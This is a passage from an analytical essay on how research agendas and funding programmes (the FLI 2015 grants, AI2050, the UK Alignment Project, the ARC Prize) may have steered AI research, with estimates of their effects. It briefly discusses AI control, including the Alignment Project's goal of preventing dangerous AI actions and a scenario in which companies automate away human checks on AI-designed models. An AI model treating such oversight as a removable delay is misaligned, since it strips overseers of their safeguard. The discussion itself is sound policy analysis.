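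That call, the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), referred applicants to the priorities document for suitable questions. They could also propose other work that would make AI more robust or beneficial, but not work that only made it more capable. The institute expected to spend roughly half the money on computer science and a fifth on policy. It preferred projects that government agencies and companies were unlikely to fund, because it hoped to pay for research that would not otherwise happen.

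*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) describes several of the program's 37 grant winners. Benja Fallenstein, who had co-written MIRI's agent-foundations agenda, won a grant to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, wanted learning systems to recognise when they could not cope with a new situation. Three teams studied how an AI system could learn people's preferences by watching them.

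The foundation Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million and later published an evaluation, *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). After a year and a half, the institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy thought nine promising projects would probably not have happened without the call. Another eight grants had gone to people in the effective altruism movement, who seemed somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that applicants would present their existing research as safety research. It had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in these judgements.

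The evaluators were also close to the programme. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the priorities document. Tegmark was the institute's president, and Russell won one of the grants. Dewey helped run the call, then joined Open Philanthropy and took part in its evaluation. The institute's staff read the text before publication.

Individual reviewers may have influenced the funding decisions as much as the list did. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten of them advanced, probably because of his support, and four won grants.

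Open Philanthropy also looked for effects on government funding. An official of the National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter that accompanied the priorities document, and Russell argued for similar language in one of the foundation's calls. This is evidence of influence, though perhaps from the letter and not from the grants. DARPA's programme on explainable AI also came at about the right time, but the evaluators knew of no causal connection, and the timing could easily be a coincidence.

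### AI2050 and the Alignment Project

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and his wife Wendy launched AI2050 in 2022 and committed $125 million to it over five years. The programme's central question is which problems people must have solved if AI has greatly benefited society by 2050. Manyika's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* gives ten. The first concerns scientific limits of current AI, such as poor causal reasoning, and the last concerns what it means to be human once people no longer have to work for a living. AGI appears in three of the ten.

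Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy that started AI2050, announced that the list would guide its investments. Schmidt Sciences, which now runs the programme, gives awards for work on one or more of the problems. But hardly any serious AI research falls outside the ten problems, so the list can't have helped much in choosing among candidates. It also could do little to attract people to new subjects, because Schmidt Futures announced the first five fellows on the day it published the list, and AI2050 selects fellows through closed nominations, so researchers cannot apply.

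Schmidt Futures promised to update the list often, but the version online in August 2026 was still from June 2023, before most of the current work on reasoning models and agents. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) expands the list's ten problems into a review paper.

Schmidt Sciences (2025) names the programme's fourth cohort of fellows. Sheila McIlraith, who sat on the Asilomar panel, will work on AI that understands people's beliefs and intentions. Another fellow hopes to combine specialised scientific models with general ones, as a step towards a "scientific" AGI. Schmidt Sciences reports that fellows published more than 100 papers and posters in leading outlets in the previous year. The programme had about 70 fellows before the new cohort, so this is an average of between one and two each. Researchers of this standing might well have published that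 many without the award.

The UK's AI Security Institute gave applicants more precise guidance when it launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. Its *Our priority research areas* starts from two goals: to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that do not attempt them. It then sets out questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental. The institute acknowledges that some areas have more detail only because it and its collaborators had worked on them. It also accepted proposals on unlisted problems and referred applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

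The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the funded projects. In one, economists study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are developing a training method whose results are easier to predict. In the third, the non-profit LawZero is building an AI system that proposes and checks hypotheses but has as little agency as possible. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, although the institute says expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals.

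Ganguli is also an AI2050 fellow, with a project on the theory of how generative models learn and reason. A strong researcher can evidently fit work in one broad area to two lists, which makes it harder to say that either list determined the work.

| Programme | Applicants | Awards | Total | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Nearly 300 | 37 | About $7 million | $190,000 |
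| AI2050, 2025 cohort | Nominations only | 28 | Over $18 million | $640,000 |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 60 | About £27 million | £450,000 |

It is too early to evaluate the Alignment Project. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, teams receive funding monthly after they report on agreed milestones. These reports can show whether a team did what it promised, but not whether it would have done the work without the grant. In February 2026 the institute promised a second round for the summer. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute still planned other academic grants. Researchers who moved into alignment for a single grant may leave the field when it ends.

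### A listed problem as a contest

Unlike a grant, a prize pays only for work that has already succeeded. The ARC Prize offers money for progress on one listed problem, learning a new task from a few examples. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) traces the prize to a 2020 contest that offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20 percent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and this approach dominated for the next three years.

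In 2024 François Chollet, who created the benchmark, and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop raised the prize money to more than $1 million. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), they wanted to encourage open research because companies no longer published most of their work. Only teams that released their solutions could win. MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5 percent, but kept its method private and received nothing. It entered again in 2025, when the puzzles were harder, and came third. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that all the winning solutions were open. MindsAI may have released its method because of the rule, but one team's decision is weak evidence of the rule's effect.

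A large prize can cost its sponsors much less than the advertised amount. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that $700,000 of that year's $1 million would go to a team that reached 85 percent. The best team reached 24 percent, so the organisers kept the $700,000 and had at most $300,000 to give out, or about $200 for each of the 1,455 teams. This was too little to pay for the research, so the prize relied on people who had other income or hoped to win.

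The number of teams barely changed between 2024 and 2025, but paper submissions rose from 47 to 90. This is some evidence that the contest drew researchers to the problem, though a few may have submitted papers they would have written anyway. The contest also popularised test-time training, which researchers had already used on other tasks. This method adjusts a network's weights on the examples in each new puzzle before the network answers.

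The ARC Prize has also attracted the large laboratories' attention. In July 2026 OpenAI objected to how the organisers had tested GPT-5.6 Sol. In a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings that every customer can use, but not software written for the benchmark. He also said that the two sides had often discussed how to test OpenAI's models. OpenAI clearly cares about the score, but the dispute doesn't show that the benchmark changed its research.

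ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 in its 2026 contest to the first eligible agent that scores 100 percent. GPT-6 Astra came close in one test setting, but ARC Prize expects leading participants to release their solutions before they can win. Small teams have far less to spend. ARC Prize puts the cost of one Astra test at $26,000, slightly more than the $25,000 the top team won in 2025.

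### How to tell whether a list redirected research

The best evidence would come from comparing researchers who won funding with similar researchers who did not. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so it has the data for this comparison. Someone could count the alignment papers that each of the 101 teams publishes in the three years before the decision and the three years after it.

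Suppose the funded teams go from one alignment paper a year to three, while the 41 unfunded teams go from one to two. The grants would account for about one extra paper a year per team, and the rest of the rise would reflect growing interest in the subject. Counting only the winners' papers would make the effect look twice as large. The fairest comparison would be between teams whose proposals reviewers rated just above and just below the cut-off, because the highest-rated teams would probably have published more even without a grant.

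Comparing funded applicants with rejected ones would measure the effect of the money, not of the list. A researcher might change subject because of the call, fail to win funding, and continue with the new subject anyway, and the comparison would miss that effect. To isolate the list's effect, one could match listed problems with unlisted ones that had previously attracted similar numbers of papers, then see whether the number of papers on the listed problems grew faster. Even this would be uncertain, since list makers tend to choose problems that are about to become popular.

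Open Philanthropy's worry about relabelled work was justified if a team's new papers use the same methods and data as its old ones and mention alignment only in their introductions.

### Public planning and the comparison of roadmaps

The Computing Community Consortium, which published the 2025 report by Jensen and colleagues, aims to turn researchers' ideas into funding programmes. In 2019 it issued a 20-year roadmap for AI research in the United States, led by Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman. Selman had also co-chaired the Asilomar panel. The roadmap prioritised systems that integrate separate abilities, work meaningfully with people, and can identify the limits of what they have learned. It also recommended national research centres and shared computing facilities.

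About two months later, the National Science Foundation announced a programme of national AI research institutes. It closely resembles the roadmap's proposals, which officials could have seen before publication. But an agency needs months to prepare such a programme, so both plans may have come from the same discussions. The dates alone don't show whether the roadmap led to the programme. A reference to the roadmap in the planning documents, or an official's account of how the programme began, would be much better evidence.

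In June 2025 a panel organised by the consortium looked back at such plans. Griffin (2025) reports in *AI's Path Forward* that the research challenges in recent AI roadmaps "remain profoundly relevant". Two of the four panellists, Gil and Selman, had reason to think so because they had written one of these roadmaps. A challenge can also stay relevant after much progress, and the panel acknowledged that language models have brought many separate abilities together in one system since the roadmaps were written.

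In the 2025 report, Jensen and colleagues set stricter conditions for what could go on their list. Each direction had to be narrow enough to exclude some projects, and most of AI2050's ten problems are too broad to meet that condition. Each also had to address a specific technical issue and include both a goal and a method. Neuromorphic AI, for example, aims to save power and space by using hardware that imitates neurons.

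Jensen and colleagues argue that governments should pay for such alternatives because companies in fierce competition concentrate on what already works. They point out that neural networks depended on decades of publicly funded research, when nobody could foresee their success. Most of them work at universities that would benefit from the money, and the National Science Foundation supported the report. The history still supports their argument, but they divide academic from industrial work too sharply. One of their six directions is AI made up of many cooperating agents, and they cite Anthropic's account of how it built such a system.

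GoodAI, an AI company in Prague, set up an AI Roadmap Institute to compare different groups' plans. Two of the three publications GoodAI lists for it are about the race to build AGI and how to avoid its dangers, so the institute seems to have turned from comparing technical routes to a political problem. It is unclear whether the institute is still active. Different starting points make routes hard to compare, as they did for the 2009 AGI Roadmap. Everitt and colleagues had an easier task when they grouped safety agendas, because problems can be matched without agreeing on the order in which to solve them.

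### When the authors control the computing power

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider what might happen after AGI. The 14 researchers did the work at Google DeepMind, but the paper does not commit the company to a plan. They describe artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system more capable than large organisations of people. ASI might come from further scaling, a new kind of AI, large groups of agents, or AI systems that improve AI. The researchers look for "frictions" that could slow each route, and treat their size as an open research question.

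Their case for taking rapid progress seriously begins with three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient at using it. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective computing power by 10 billion.

The result depends heavily on the yearly multiplier. If it were 8 instead of 10, the total after ten years would be about 1.1 billion, roughly a ninth as much. The authors therefore also consider a scenario in which investment stops growing but the cost of a fixed task still falls by a factor of four each year. A task that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $244,000 after six years and $950 after ten.

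Several frictions could slow AI progress. Developers might run out of good training data, although models may be able to learn from their own experience. More capable models might need much more computing power to run. Each further gain in ability might also require exponentially more computing power, in which case even very fast growth in computing would produce only steady progress. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to eventually limit any self-accelerating growth, but nobody knows when this would happen in AI research done by AI. They recommend measuring how much AI research is done by AI systems and tracking the frictions as they appear.

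In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal.

A laboratory can begin work on such a goal without persuading an outside funder, so if it has the computing power, its plans are a better guide to what will happen next than a workshop report. The plans are weaker evidence of what matters most, because the laboratory benefits if others accept its priorities. The laboratory may also judge its own success. OpenAI used its own measurements when it announced its automated intern, whereas outside organisers score ARC Prize entries.

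Control over computing power also affects how people see the items on a list. Suppose AI systems could design new models in a day, but people needed a month to check each one. A company that wants faster progress would see that month as a delay it could remove by automating the check, while someone worried about losing control of AI would see it as a safeguard. A government drawing up its own list might therefore write "keep human checks fast enough to be practical" where the company would write "remove the delay".

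Public programmes are smaller than Genewein and colleagues' imaginary billion-dollar task, which would cost about six times as much as the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, all of AI2050 and the Alignment Project combined. Companies are also involved in some of these programmes. James Manyika, who compiled the AI2050 list and co-chairs the programme, is a senior vice president at Google. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic and Microsoft also back it.

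The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* quotes Mia Glaese of OpenAI, who argues that independent teams need to test different approaches. A government institute runs the selection, which should help keep the teams independent. A grant for research that finds serious faults in a donor's own safety methods would be stronger evidence of independence.

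### Whether AGI should be the field's guiding goal

The ARC Prize foundation calls itself "The North Star to AGI". Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, think that researchers should give up that star. Their argument has six steps:

1. Researchers should choose goals with scientific, engineering or social merit, and help the public to tell hype from reality.
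2. People disagree about what AGI means, but the shared word makes them seem to agree.
3. A vague goal leads to claims that nobody can test. It also hides choices about values and lets developers put off deciding what a system is for.
4. Money, prestige and benchmark rankings can make a goal popular whatever its merit, while people outside a few rich companies have little say in choosing it.
5. Better definitions of AGI would not solve these problems, because people want AGI as a single unifying goal, and the word itself encourages hype.
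6. Researchers should therefore pursue many specific goals, chosen with the help of more disciplines and communities.

OpenAI has publicly defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports, its agreement with Microsoft instead counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

Supporters of a shared goal can reply that people with rival designs can cooperate without an exact definition, as they did on the 2009 AGI Roadmap. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also credit Meredith Ringel Morris and others at Google DeepMind, who proposed levels of AGI similar to those used for self-driving cars and discussed the disagreements openly.

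The ARC Prize is a partial counterexample to the third step, because its founders turned a vague goal into a test that systems can clearly fail. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues expect such tests to become one more benchmark on which laboratories chase high scores, with extra attention from the press. The confusion over Astra's scores from different test settings partly supports this view, but the contest has also produced methods that anyone can examine. Its success seems to owe more to the precise test than to the word AGI, which may mainly have helped attract entrants and publicity.

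The fourth step describes real problems, but AGI may not be their main cause. The largest models cost so much to train that universities could not afford them even if companies stopped using the term. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that talk of AGI makes exclusion worse, and they give examples but do not measure how much worse. One could test the claim by comparing funders with similar budgets to see whether those that name AGI as a goal support fewer methods and fewer kinds of researcher.

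Most of the disagreement is about the fifth step. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they can't rule out an account of AGI that avoids the problems. Their main objection is that a single goal conflicts with having many. Yet a field can share a distant goal and still support a variety of nearer ones, as AI2050 tries to do. The Future of Life Institute also combined the two in its call, giving priority to research that would still matter if AI far surpassed its present abilities while asking for work on specific questions in law, economics and computer science. AAAI's loaded survey question about pursuing AGI directly does not settle whether AGI is useful as a distant goal.

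Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that researchers who want an overarching goal should aim to support and benefit human beings. This goal seems open to their own second objection, since almost everybody accepts the phrase but people disagree deeply about what it requires. They answer that democratic debate could settle what counts as a benefit, and that there are established methods for checking whether a technology meets people's needs. The second answer is stronger, because a hospital can measure whether a diagnostic program helps its patients without first deciding whether the program is a step towards AGI.
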